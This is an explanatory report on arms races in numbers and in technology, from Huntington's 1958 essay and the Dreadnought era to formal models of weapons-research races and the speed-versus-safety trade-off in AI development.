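# Arms races in numbers and arms races in technology, from ironclads to AI

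## What an arms race is, and how it can run in numbers or in technology

An arms race is a peacetime competition in which two states, or two alliances, build up their armed forces in response to each other. They can do this by adding more of what they have or by replacing it with something better. In 1890 Germany added 20,000 men to its army, after France had reorganised its own and made many more young men liable for service. Germany's existing soldiers remained as useful as before. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship built around big guns alone, which made every navy's older battleships obsolete, including Britain's.

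In *Arms Races*, the American political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958) used both episodes to distinguish two kinds of competition. In a quantitative race, the rivals mainly add soldiers or more of an existing weapon. In a qualitative race, they mainly replace existing weapons with new and more effective kinds. One familiar maxim advises a state that wants peace to prepare for war, while another holds that arms races inevitably lead to war. Huntington asked when each is true, and argued as part of his answer that quantitative races are more likely to end in war than qualitative ones.

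### What counts as a race

*Arms Race* (Downs and Moran, 2018) dates the phrase to the 1850s. People began to see arms races as a disorder that needed explaining only after the First World War. Ordinary political calculation did not seem to explain such a long and terrible war, and politicians and the public took up the idea that arms competition could make war inevitable.

Huntington defines an arms race more narrowly than people do in everyday use, as "a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions with conflicting purposes or mutual fears. Each side has to be arming because of the other, and the increase can be in quantity or in quality. Huntington counted thirteen such races from 1840 onwards, including the naval race between Britain and France and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union, but conceded that the list and its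 dates might seem arbitrary.

A state can arm heavily without being in a race. Its government may want to help an industry or reduce unemployment, or may believe that it needs a certain force whatever other states do. Huntington's example is the United States Navy, which grew in the 1880s and 1890s for reasons that apparently had nothing to do with any other power. Moran, who wrote the naval part of *Arms Race*, describes the United States of the early 1890s as more an "interested observer" than a participant. The country laid down its first three first-class battleships in 1890, and Congress insisted on limiting their range so that nobody could suspect it of imperial ambitions. Moran thinks most of the navies that expanded in those years did so because, after some thirty years of chaotic technical change, admiralties had worked out what a modern warship should look like. Someone who looked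 only at the spending figures could easily mistake this growth for a race.

Huntington also rejected the idea of a "general" arms race among many powers. If several states arm at once, he argued, either they are not responding to one another or they are engaged in separate two-sided rivalries.

Two states can respond to each other's arming only if their forces could be used against each other, so a state that has only an army cannot race one that has only a navy. The forces can be of different types, as when one side's bombers race the other side's air-defence fighters. But then a simple count no longer shows who is ahead, and somebody has to judge how well one weapon works against the other. Each government must also know roughly what its rival is doing, though its information is often poor. In 1956, reports of Soviet aircraft production helped persuade the US Congress to give the Air Force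 an extra $900 million. By some accounts, those reports later proved to be considerably exaggerated.

In *Understanding the Arms Race* (1982), the strategist Colin Gray doubted whether the term "arms race" refers to anything real. States that think they may have to fight each other naturally try to keep a favourable balance of forces, and wars seldom break out between states that had never thought of each other as enemies, so some overlap between arms build-ups and wars is to be expected. An "arms race" might be mainly a metaphor for ordinary defence preparation. Later in the same essay, however, Gray accepted that the Americans and Soviets were in a race, in which one side jogged while the other ran. Comparing arms races is still difficult, because the result depends on which build-ups are counted as races.

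A numerical threshold makes the definition of an arms race easier to apply. Colonel Richard Jennings (1974), in *The US/Soviet Arms Competition*, a study for the National War College in Washington, required armaments to grow by an average of at least 5 percent a year for at least three years. The rival had to show a corresponding increase within one year, plus whatever time it needed to develop the force. When Jennings applied this rule to American and Soviet defence budgets from 1947 to 1973, the result depended on how he measured spending. Total spending, adjusted for inflation, had grown by about 6 percent a year in the United States and 5 to 7 percent in the Soviet Union, so the period as a whole barely qualified as a race. Measured as a share of national output, the same spending did not qualify over the period as a whole.

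### Two ways to gain strength

Huntington called the two routes to greater strength expansion and innovation. Before the nineteenth century neither of them led very far.

The size of an eighteenth-century army depended on population, and in a farming society population depended on land. A ruler who wanted to expand his army greatly therefore needed more territory, which meant conquest or a share in the partition of a weaker neighbour. Military service was also limited to a small class. The spread of democracy and of the idea of a "nation in arms" changed this. Once a state could conscript all its young men, the size of its army was limited by how many civilians it needed to keep the army supplied, and factories could make weapons for all the new soldiers.

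A government with conscription can expand its army without new inventions, by passing laws that keep conscripts in uniform for longer or call up more men from each age group. The continental powers did both before 1914 (Stevenson, 2016, *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*). This enlarged their standing armies and their trained reserves.

Huntington points out that a sailing warship of 1850 did not differ fundamentally from one of 1650. Shipyards could build such a ship in a few months, and a navy could use it for most of a century. Moran argues in *Arms Race* that the idea of a naval race "could have no meaning" in these conditions. Even if a rival outspent Britain for several years, its new ships would count for little beside what Britain had accumulated over decades. Industrial technology made old ships lose their value quickly, so a challenger could hope to catch up.

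1914-1918-online's *Arms race prior to 1914 armament policy* traces steam-powered ironclads and the movement of troops by railway to the first Industrial Revolution (about 1750 to 1850). The second brought cheap steel, better machine tools and nitrogen-based explosives, and with them machine guns that fired 600 bullets a minute and field guns that fired hundreds of shells an hour. Officers often doubted the value of untested devices, but with seven major powers watching each other in Europe, it was hard to keep refusing a weapon once one or two of the others had adopted it.

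Jennings counted a change as qualitative only if it made the preceding technology obsolete. Better shells would not count, because they make an existing gun more effective without replacing it. This report uses "weapon generation" in the same sense, to mean a class of weapon that makes the class before it largely obsolete. Jennings also required that new forms of weapon replace the old about every five years on average, whereas before the Second World War revolutionary changes had come about every ten or twenty years.

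### Ratios, parity and the temptation to strike first

A government can decide how much to arm by fixing an absolute figure, which it believes it needs whatever others have, or by setting a ratio-goal, the strength it wants relative to its rival, such as 3 to 2. Britain used both methods at once. It set the number of its battleships relative to those of other navies, and the number of its cruisers by the needs of its empire.

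Huntington observed that arms races would be impossible if every state had absolute goals. Suppose one navy wants exactly 40 ships and its rival wants a lead of 3 to 2. The rival builds 60 and both stop. If the first navy instead wants parity, or rough equality of strength, it also builds up to 60. The rival then needs 90 to restore its lead, the first navy builds up to 90, and the rival needs 135. The two goals cannot both be met, so each full round makes both fleets 50% larger until one government runs out of money or gives up its goal.

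Lewis Fry Richardson published a mathematical model of this kind of process in 1960. As Downs summarises it in *Arms Race*, each side's increase depends on the other's increase in the previous period. If the responses are weak enough, arms production settles into a stable rate of growth, but if they are too strong, it accelerates until the two sides can no longer sustain it, and then war follows. The model's weakness is that it treats governments as reacting automatically. Later researchers who re-examined the naval races of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries found that governments were more calculating than the model assumes. Typically, a weaker state was trying to improve its position and a stronger one was committed to preventing it.

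This fits Huntington's estimate that in nine out of ten arms races, the challenger's slogan is parity or superiority. A state that already leads by 2 to 1 seldom gains enough security from a lead of 3 to 1 to justify the cost and the extra tension.

When a government aims for a certain ratio of weapons to a rival's, the goal usually outlasts the weapons it was first set for. Suppose a government wants three warships for every two of its rival's, and has 60 against 40. If a new type of warship makes all 100 obsolete, the government will still want a ratio of 3 to 2, but it will have to reach it again with the new type, starting from almost nothing.

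A government that sees its favourable ratio slipping away can look for allies, build more weapons, do nothing, or start a preventive war, attacking now because it expects to be weaker later. Huntington thought preventive war might even be rational for a state that had no diplomatic options and doubted its ability to keep up. He saw Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 partly in this way, since the Americans had begun a naval programme that would have ended Japanese superiority in the western Pacific. He also thought Egypt's rearmament with Soviet weapons was one reason Israel attacked in 1956. Preventive war makes sense only to a government that is fairly sure the balance will shift against it and believes it can still win now.

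### Most races are mixtures

Competition in artificial intelligence (AI) also involves things that can be counted and things that go out of date. A developer trains a model by feeding it huge amounts of data and adjusting the numbers inside it, called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Once training is finished, people can run the model as often as they like to answer questions or carry out tasks. Training and running a model both use compute, the calculation that the chips supply. Some developers keep the weights to themselves and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and the developer cannot recall.

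Arms races have rarely been only in numbers or only in technology. Huntington thought that most involve both expansion and innovation, but that every race begins in numbers, because the rivals state their goals as ratios of military strength. Jennings described how each major change in technology sets off a race to build more of the new weapon, and how that race lasts until the next breakthrough. After the *Dreadnought* appeared, for example, Britain and Germany competed to build battleships of the same type.

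The labels therefore describe what predominates. Stevenson calls the land race before 1914 quantitative because the machine guns, mobile heavy artillery and aircraft then entering service contributed little to the rise in spending. Equipment of every kind probably took less than a quarter of continental army budgets, and governments were competing chiefly to have more trained men and to mobilise faster. Stevenson classifies a race by where the money and effort went, while Jennings looked at how often one generation of weapons replaced another. These tests can give different results. If two navies replaced their battleships every five years and also doubled the number each time, the race would be qualitative by Jennings's test and might well be quantitative by Stevenson's.

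## Huntington's argument that races in numbers are the more dangerous

Huntington had two reasons for thinking that races in numbers are more likely to end in war. First, a race in numbers tends to leave one state clearly ahead, whereas each major invention in a race in technology restarts the competition on equal terms. Second, a race in numbers takes more and more money and people out of civilian life, and governments stir up hostility to justify the sacrifice, while a race in technology mostly moves money from old weapons to new ones. Both reasons depend on assumptions that can be questioned, some of them with evidence from Huntington's own essay.

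### How invention levels the rivals

Huntington compared a race in numbers to a marathon of unknown length. The side with more resources and determination pulls ahead, and a rival that has fallen well behind will almost never catch up. The race ends when one or both run out of strength, or when the runner about to fall behind pulls out a gun. Huntington wrote of superiority in quality that "once achieved it is always lost." He compared a race in technology to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a new starting line, so the loser of one can hope to win the next.

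The argument holds only if neither side can keep an invention to itself for long. Before 1914, private firms developed most weapons and sold them to any government that would pay, so the great powers had much the same equipment. Governments later took over much of the research and made it secret, but Huntington expected laboratories working on the same problem to reach the same answer at about the same time. The Soviet Union had an atomic bomb four years after the United States and, by his count, a hydrogen weapon ten months after. In 1957 the two countries were level in their efforts to build long-range missiles. He treated the American monopoly of the atomic bomb as an exception, because the United States had developed the bomb in one conflict and carried it over into another.

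Long production times also help the side that starts second. A modern weapon takes several years to go from design to production in quantity. News of it leaks out in the meantime, and the rival can begin its own programme before the inventor has enough of the weapon to win a war. Huntington's example was the *Merrimac*, a Confederate ironclad in the American Civil War, which destroyed two wooden warships on one day in March 1862 and met a Union ironclad the next.

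A simple example shows how much levelling to expect. Country A inherits 60 warships and builds 6 a year, while Country B inherits 20 and builds 4 a year. The table gives each side's number of useful ships in three cases, with A's first.

| End of year | No new type | New type, both start at once | New type, B starts two years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72 to 28 | 12 to 8 | 0 to 8 |
| 5 | 90 to 40 | 30 to 20 | 18 to 20 |
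| 6 | 96 to 44 | 36 to 24 | 24 to 24 |
| 10 | 120 to 60 | 60 to 40 | 48 to 40 |

Without a new type of ship, A has 90 ships and B has 40 after five years. B's fleet has grown from a third of the size of A's to 44 percent, but A's lead has also grown, from 40 ships to 50, and it keeps growing by two a year.

If a new type makes the old ships worthless and both countries start building it at once, after five years A has 30 ships and B has 20. A has lost the lead its old ships gave it, but it still builds three ships for every two of B's, so B stays at two-thirds of A's strength however often the type changes. Frequent invention does keep the absolute gap small, since with a new type every five years A is never more than 10 ships ahead.

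B does better if it moves first. With a two-year start, it leads until year six, when both countries have 24 ships, and then falls behind. To avoid falling behind, B would have to introduce another new type about every six years and get the same head start each time.

Huntington claimed that a race in technology tends towards equality whatever ratio the two sides want. The example supports only the narrower claim that innovation erases inherited stocks but not differences in building rate. Parity therefore lasts only if innovation is very frequent, which keeps the gap in ships small, or if the weaker side innovates first. Huntington also advised the stronger side to introduce an inevitable invention itself, as Britain did with the *Dreadnought* and the United States with the hydrogen bomb. If A took that advice and got the two-year start, it would lead by 30 to 12 after five years, a more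 unequal ratio than the 90 to 40 it would have had without the invention.

### Whether parity keeps the peace

Even where innovation produces parity, the argument holds only if parity makes war less likely. Huntington stated this condition, writing that a race in technology lowers the risk of war "in so far as" equality of power does.

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether equal or unequal power is more likely to prevent war. Those who favour parity argue that neither of two equal states can expect an easy victory. Those who favour preponderance, a clear superiority on one side, reply that two equal states may each believe they would win, whereas a clearly weaker state knows it would lose and the stronger can usually get its way without fighting.

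Some of Huntington's own historical examples support the view that a preponderance of power can be stable. He observed that some of the most stable balances had been unequal, including the long periods in which France accepted a navy about two-thirds the size of Britain's. The treaties after the First World War left Germany and Japan with smaller forces than their rivals, and those limits lasted until 1934. He thought they broke down because the groups that took power in both countries would not accept inferiority, and that inequality alone would not have ended them.

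Huntington also thought that war becomes more likely just before superiority passes from one side to the other. In the example where B moves first, that shift comes in year six. B's government can foresee it and has a reason to attack in year four or five. A series of inventions could produce many such shifts.

The best defence of Huntington's argument is that a state has less reason to fight over a lead it might regain. In a technology race, a state that expects to lose one round but has a fair chance in the next gives up little by waiting. Falling behind in a race in numbers is close to permanent, so a state that expects this has more reason to fight at once. On this reading, the prospect of recovery does more to keep the peace than equality at any given moment.

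### Whether one invention could be decisive

According to Jennings, the French sociologist Raymond Aron saw competition in the quality of weapons, more than in their numbers, as the main threat to coexistence between the United States and the Soviet Union. A growing stockpile changes the balance slowly and more or less in the open, while an invention might change it suddenly.

In *Coexistence and Ideology* (1958), Aron described a "balance of terror" that lasts as long as neither nuclear rival can be sure of destroying all of the other's means of retaliation at one blow. To upset that balance decisively, such an invention would have to give one side superiority in attack and defence at the same time. If the Soviet Union had a monopoly of ballistic missiles and an effective defence against aircraft as well, the United States would be at its mercy. The missiles alone would not be enough, because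 American bombers flew from many scattered bases and those that got through could still cause enormous devastation.

Aron answered much of this worry himself in the same Partisan Review (1958) essay, where he judged a decisive breakthrough highly improbable. Huntington's argument can still hold if inventions arrive some years apart, provided that none of them removes the other side's ability to strike back.

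Aron returned to the question two decades later, after both superpowers had adopted MIRV, which puts several warheads on one missile and aims each at its own target. Such an invention might have given one side a substantial superiority and endangered the other's forces. In *Arms Control and Peace Research*, Aron (1979) concluded that the two sides had instead regained the same stability, with more weapons and at greater expense. He was less sure about the years ahead, because experts expected the Soviet Union to be able to destroy some 90 percent of America's land-based missiles by about 1983. Even then, American submarines and bombers could have retaliated.

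Parity in nuclear weapons also makes limited wars more likely, because once both sides can destroy each other, neither can credibly threaten nuclear war over a small attack. Aron made this point in 1958 and again in 1979. In *Raymond Aron*, Michael Krepon quotes an equally sceptical line from Aron's *Peace and War*, that the search for stability through mutual deterrence had been "no more successful" than the search for it through the balance of power. Huntington would probably have accepted more limited wars if they helped to avoid total war, since he regarded limited war and the technological arms race as two possible substitutes for the total wars of the first half of the century.

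Jeremy Stone, who directed the Federation of American Scientists, raised another difficulty when the federation reprinted Huntington's essay in 1987. Huntington assumed that the weaker side would always be able to catch up, but Stone pointed out that it might pull ahead. The Soviet Union could do so through the skill of its scientists, an economic crisis in the West or a Western loss of interest in the contest. When the West was ahead, it would simply wait for the Soviet Union to catch up, but a determined Soviet leadership might not be so patient. In the ship example, B has eight modern ships after two years and A has none, and a ruthless government in B's position would act then.

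The reply has to rest on production times. A country's lead in a new weapon is its head start multiplied by its building rate, so even a two-year head start yields only a few weapons if they are slow to build. The reply is weaker for weapons that factories can build quickly or that a government can develop in secret. The American atomic monopoly offers some reassurance, since the government did not take preventive action against the Soviet Union even though a small but vocal group called for it. But the monopoly lasted four years, and a different government might have taken that action.

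### What each kind of race costs at home

Huntington's second mechanism works inside each country. In a race in numbers, the main question is how many resources to move from civilian to military use. The share of national output that goes to weapons rises, and if the race is in soldiers, more young men serve for longer. Governments need public support for this, so they arouse enthusiasm at home and hostility towards the rival, as the European alliances did between 1907 and 1914. Eventually the cost and tension of continuing may seem worse than the risks of war, and by then the government cannot easily calm the public.

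The same pressure can lead to an agreement. Argentina and Chile armed against each other through the 1890s over their boundary and their rivalry in South America, and neglected public works to pay for guns and ships. In August 1901 Chile's president told the American minister that the country must either use its armaments or reduce them. The following year the two governments agreed to limit their navies and send the remaining boundary disputes to arbitration. Huntington thought cost leads to an agreement only when both sides feel it about equally. Russia was short of money when it sponsored the first Hague peace conference, but a German delegate assured the others that taxes were not crushing the German people.

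In a race in technology, governments must decide how soon to replace old weapons with new ones. Scientists and specialist firms do most of the work, and most people need not take part. Huntington argued that such a race does not normally raise military budgets unless a government tries to keep both the old forces and the new. He cited British naval spending, which fell after the ironclad and again after the *Dreadnought*, and American military spending, which fell and then recovered only slightly between 1953 and 1956 as the armed forces adopted nuclear weapons.

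The American figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the Korean War ended in 1953. When Jennings left out the cost of wars, American defence spending was roughly level after the build-up of 1950 to 1953. Soviet spending rose fairly steadily while the Soviet forces were becoming more technical, and large cuts in Soviet troops between 1956 and 1959 brought only moderate savings. A race in technology can evidently be costly, as Aron's remark about the expense of MIRV also suggests. But both economies were growing, and Jennings found that the burden of arms on the two populations, relative to what they could afford, fell after the mid-1950s. Huntington's mechanism may still hold if it depends on how much people have to give up.

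Jennings also looked for the hostility that Huntington expected a race in numbers to arouse. American fear of war with the Soviet Union rose steeply between 1946 and 1951, then gradually declined, apart from jumps in 1960 and 1968. Jennings classed only 1949 to 1953 as an intense race in numbers. Just 5 percent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the Soviet Union in 1954, compared with 34 percent in 1973. This roughly fits Huntington's argument. But fear peaked after the communist coup in Czechoslovakia, the Berlin blockade and the outbreak of the Korean War, and those crises could explain both the fear and the arming. Jennings had no comparable polls from the Soviet side.

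### When war is likeliest

Huntington also argued that war is most likely near the start of a race. The first dangerous moment comes when one state, the challenger, begins to arm and its rival has to respond. If the rival finds allies or starts arming at once, peace may last. If it launches a preventive war, the race is over. If it does nothing, a second dangerous moment follows some years later, when it realises how weak it has become and tries frantically to recover. The challenger sees this as preparation for war and may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage. Huntington saw the belated British and French response to German rearmament in the 1930s as an example of this.

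A race that gets past these moments settles into regular increases that both sides come to expect. The final balance usually falls between the old ratio and the one the challenger wanted. Huntington thought even a long race in numbers was more likely to end in peace than in war.

The claim that the beginning of an arms race is the dangerous part is hard to reconcile with the rest of Huntington's essay. If a race in numbers imposes a growing burden until the public demands an end to it, the danger should increase with time. He also wrote that rapid innovation makes arms races "always beginning, never ending", so by the same claim a race in technology should be dangerous throughout.

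Experience can partly resolve the second problem. Much of the early danger comes from not knowing how the challenged state will respond. By the third or fourth new weapon, each side has seen the other respond several times, so a new weapon need not bring back all the uncertainty of the first challenge. The conflict over the growing burden is harder to remove, and a race in numbers may have one dangerous period at the start and another much later.

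### Two versions of the thesis

Huntington also stated his main thesis in two ways that are not equivalent. In the body of the essay, he wrote that war becomes more likely the more quantitative the race is, assuming the two sides' grievances are fairly equal. In his summary, he wrote that a quantitative race is more likely than a qualitative one to reach a "definite end", which could be war, an arms agreement or victory for one side.

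Suppose that ten races in numbers produce four wars, three agreements and three victories, and that ten races in technology produce four wars and six rivalries that drag on. The summary version of Huntington's claim would then be true, because all ten races in numbers ended and only four of the races in technology did, but the version about war would be false, because each kind produced four wars.

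The domestic burden best supports the summary version of Huntington's argument, because it explains why a race in numbers cannot go on forever. Chile's president saw war as only one of two ways out. For the stronger version, Huntington had to explain why the pressure so often ends in war, and he pointed to an aroused public and the fears of the state about to fall behind.

A long rivalry may still end in war. Stone stressed that the risk might be low in any one year but serious over decades. If the chance of war is 1 percent each year, the chance over forty years is about one in three.

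Colin Gray objected that real races are mixed, which makes it hard to say what either version applies to. But the version about war is a matter of degree, and a mixed race can be divided into stretches of building between new weapons. The length of each stretch is then what matters. In the ship example where both countries start together, A's lead reaches 10 ships if the type changes every five years and 40 if it changes every twenty. So a race where new weapons are rare will behave mostly like a race in numbers.

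Gray (1974) made a stronger objection in *The Urge to Compete*, arguing that when a race ends in war this proves nothing, except possibly that the rivals were wise to arm. A government that expects to fight soon will buy weapons it can have soon, which usually means more of the existing kinds, while one that expects years of peace has time for long research. The editors of the 1987 reprint suggested this as a common-sense explanation of the pattern. Huntington came close to it himself when he wrote that if a state in a technological race stopped innovating and multiplied its existing weapons, this would be a fairly clear sign that it meant to go to war. A race in numbers would then be more a symptom of approaching war than a cause of it. Huntington could plausibly answer that the cost and the hostility add to the danger even when the expectation of war came first, but a list of races and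 their outcomes cannot show whether they do.

### Capping numbers and leaving invention free

Huntington concluded that arms treaties should cap numbers and leave innovation free. He argued that governments can control how many weapons they build much more easily than they can control scientific discovery, and that limiting one kind of competition pushes rivals towards the other. He thought a ban on building and testing intercontinental missiles "might well be disastrous" if the two sides responded by multiplying aircraft and bases. For the same reason, he preferred an effective anti-missile weapon to a huge shelter programme, which would cost more and frighten the public. He expected treaties to work best when they were narrow and formed part of a wider political settlement.

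The advice is sound only if the thesis behind it is right. The political scientist Robert Jervis pointed out in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that if arms control is meant to make war less likely, any theory of it must rest on a theory of what causes war. If large numbers of weapons result mainly from hostile intentions, capping them will do less good than Huntington hoped.

A cap on one type of weapon can lead rivals to race in numbers of another, instead of pushing them towards technology as Huntington expected. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 limited battleships. Gray quotes the scholar Hedley Bull as saying that within two years all the signatories were laying down cruisers up to the maximum the treaty allowed, and that by 1927 to 1929 the cruiser race between Britain and the United States was causing serious friction. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation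 Talks (SALT), which capped American and Soviet missiles in 1972, fits Huntington's expectation better. Gray thought the early evidence suggested that it had encouraged competition in technology.

In 1972 the two governments also agreed to give up almost all defence against missiles, the invention Huntington had recommended. Aron described this as a decision to guarantee that both countries stayed vulnerable, so that neither would be tempted to strike first. He had reasoned in 1958 that an effective defence was half of the only breakthrough that could decisively upset the balance of terror. A treaty that left all innovation free would have allowed such a defence. Huntington's rule therefore needs an exception for inventions that could take away a rival's ability to retaliate.

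## What models of weapons-research races predict

Huntington expected competition in technology to keep rivals roughly equal, and this equality to calm them. Formal models help to check both steps because their assumptions about what each state wants and can do are explicit. They suggest that rivals may do research most intensely when they are equal, and that a single invention can cause a war if both sides expect it to be decisive.

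### Effort when a state is ahead, behind or level

Before the Second World War, the major powers devoted on average less than 1 percent of their military spending to research. After the war, the share grew to between 11 and 13 percent, according to Koubi's *Military Technology Races* (1999). Between 1981 and 1987, the American defence budget grew by 38 percent, while the part spent on research doubled.

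The political scientist Koubi modelled such races as two states trying to develop the same weapon, with development divided into several stages. Research is costly, and spending more raises the chance of completing a stage but does not guarantee it. A state's gain depends on its strength relative to its rival, since a new weapon can devalue those the rival already has. Koubi's example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, which could have devalued the Soviet nuclear force if it had worked.

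A simplified version shows the reasoning, though its cost formula is chosen for easy arithmetic and is not Koubi's own. Let V(m, n) be the value of the race to a state with m stages left when its rival has n left. The state's effort, x, is the number of stages it can expect to complete per year, and it costs x²/2 a year. The rival's effort is y, and r is the rate at which governments discount the future. Then

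r · V(m, n) = x · [V(m − 1, n) − V(m, n)] − x²/2 + y · [V(m, n − 1) − V(m, n)]

The terms on the right are the expected gain from the state's own progress, the cost of its research and the expected loss from the rival's progress. The state's best effort is x = V(m − 1, n) − V(m, n), which is the value it gains by completing the next stage.

Koubi found that the laggard tends to outspend the leader. This makes sense if being behind is dangerous and a bigger lead adds little. Suppose being one stage behind is worth 20, being level 50, being one stage ahead 60 and being two ahead 65. A laggard one stage behind then gains 30 by completing the next stage, while the leader gains only 5.

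Koubi (1998), in *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements*, had instead concluded that the leader outspends the laggard, that both work harder when the laggard catches up, and that states tend to spend most when they are level. The results probably differ because of the prize, since the later article links a hard-working leader to winner-take-all races. The simplified model gives the 1998 pattern if the first state to finish two stages gets a prize of 1, the other gets nothing and r is 10 percent.

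| Stages left | Effort of the first state | Effort of the second state |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The first state to complete a stage speeds up its research because the prize is close, while its rival slackens because it will probably lose. If the rival catches up, its effort nearly triples. The two states work hardest when they are level near the finish, and less hard when they are level at the start.

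Koubi's 1998 article also found that states can agree to restrict research only early in a race, before any major breakthrough. In the simplified race, each state at first values its prospects at 0.18 of the prize, because research is expensive and it may lose. Both would therefore prefer a treaty that divided the prize equally. Once one state has completed a stage, it values its position at 0.53 of the prize and would refuse half. Governments that wanted to ban a dangerous invention would have to agree to give it up when they know least about it.

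A treaty that gave the leader 60 percent and the laggard 40 would still leave both better off than racing, so the most likely obstacle to such a deal is that neither state can trust the other to keep it. Koubi's results concern spending and treaties and do not show when this mistrust would lead to war.

### Why an expected breakthrough can cause a war

War is destructive, so two states that agree on who would probably win can always find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why they may still fight. Suppose country A is about to become stronger than country B. A can promise not to exploit its strength later, but it will then have an incentive to demand more, and no higher authority can hold it to its promise. B may then start a preventive war, even if it doesn't expect A ever to attack, to avoid the peace terms it would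 have to accept once A is stronger.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gave a simple condition for this. Let Δ be the increase in A's chance of winning a war between this year and next, and let d be the share of the disputed territory's value that a war would destroy. If both governments care enough about the future, B fights now when

Δ(1 − d) > d

The left side is what B gains by fighting now instead of later, and the right side is what the war costs.

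Suppose A has a 40 percent chance of winning a war today and will have a 70 percent chance next year, when it expects to have a new weapon. War would destroy 20 percent of the territory's value. Then Δ(1 − d) is 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24, which is more than the 0.2 that war would destroy, so B fights. War now gives B a 60 percent chance of the 80 percent that survives, which is worth 0.48. Next year A could expect 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, from a war and would accept no less in peace, leaving B with 0.44. A could let B have the whole territory this year, but that would make up for the later loss only if B valued next year's benefits at less than about 93 percent of this year's.

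The speed of the change matters as well as its size. Suppose B values each year at 95 percent of the year before. If A's chance of winning jumps to 70 percent next year, peace is worth at most 0.47 to B, which is worse than war. If A's chance rises to 70 percent in three equal yearly steps, A can concede the whole territory for three years, and peace is worth up to 0.52, which is better than war. This counts against Huntington and supports Aron's worry about sudden inventions.

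An invention that is only possible can have the same effect. If A has a 50 percent chance of getting a weapon next year that would guarantee victory, its expected chance of winning rises from 40 to 70 percent, as in the example. B has the same reason to attack, provided B is indifferent to risk and A has only one chance to get the weapon.

The prediction depends on whether the invention would give A a decisive lead, one that A could use to win a war or extract lasting concessions before B caught up. It also depends on how destructive war would be. If war would destroy half of what is at stake, Δ would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible. This fits Aron's view that the balance of terror lasts as long as both sides can retaliate. An invention that took away that ability would increase Δ and reduce d.

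The model assumes that both governments agree about the odds, that both see the change coming and that the winner keeps its gains for good. A secret programme would give B no reason to attack, at least until B discovered it. Fearon also doubted that preventive motives are often enough by themselves to cause a war. In 1914 Russia's growing power made German leaders more willing to risk a general war, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.

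A rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by limiting its new strength or giving some of it away. Fearon compares this to the old practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. Promises alone are harder to believe. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a possible American lead in AI, for the case where adversaries are confident that the United States would exploit it.

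### Why large stockpiles can make a race safer

Fearon's *Arming and Arms Races* (2011) models a race in numbers. In each period, two equal states decide whether to build another weapon and then whether to attack. An attacker wins if it has at least m times as many weapons as the defender. If m is 1.5 and each state has two weapons, a state that secretly builds a third has just enough to win. With three each, a fourth weapon gives a ratio of only 1.33, so both can safely stop building. If m is 1.1, they can't safely stop until they have eleven each.

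The equilibrium can therefore be a race that ends peacefully, but states that expect the build-up to cost too much may instead fight at the start. The model assumes that weapons never go out of date. A new generation of weapons would leave each state with only a few useful ones, and a small head start could again be enough to win. Fearon found that the earlier a state departs from the expected pattern of building, the greater the danger of war, which fits Huntington's view that the beginning of a race is the dangerous part. When the rivals are unequal, however, the danger may grow as the race goes on.

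Powell's article supports Huntington's other mechanism, the burden at home. A state may attack because deterring its rival indefinitely would cost more than fighting once. President Eisenhower considered this in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He wrote that the cost of staying ahead "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. The argument applies to any expensive race, including one in technology.

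### How close rivals take risks

A race in technology can also end in an accident. Edward Teller, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere. The team showed that this was improbable, but Teller and others remained worried until after the first test in 1945.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models the choice between speed and safety when two states race to develop a dangerous technology, such as a new biological weapon. Each state has a research capability x and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which leaves it with performance k = x − s. The winner uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. A state receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely, where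 η measures how much it minds losing.

The chance that state 1 wins is e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)), where k₁ and k₂ are the two states' levels of performance and m is decisiveness, or how much a small lead in performance improves the odds. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6 and 99 percent if m is 50.

Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting corners. In the extreme case, the better performer always wins. If each state also knows the other's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. So here too, states compete hardest when their capabilities are nearly equal. With η at 0.9, a lead of 0.45 gives a 50 percent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.09 gives a 90 percent chance.

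Knowing a rival's capability can reduce or increase the danger, because states that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close sacrifice safety. The second effect is stronger when decisiveness is high, and the race is then safer if each state knows only its own capability. The race is safer with both capabilities known when decisiveness is low. In one illustration with strong enmity, the switch occurs when decisiveness (m) is about 6.

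Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer of success, and the United States was spending heavily on the project. But the United States had entered the war in December 1941, which could explain the change without the model.

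The outcome of a race can depend on how quickly each side learns that its rival has stopped, which is different from knowing how capable the rival is. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh modelled two firms whose research increases the risk of a shared disaster, and noted that the model may also apply to states. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both can stop without fearing that the other will race on alone, and research never goes beyond a definite limit. If they find out slowly enough, both may race until disaster comes. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) similarly finds that breaking an agreement to go slowly is more attractive when the rival takes longer to respond.

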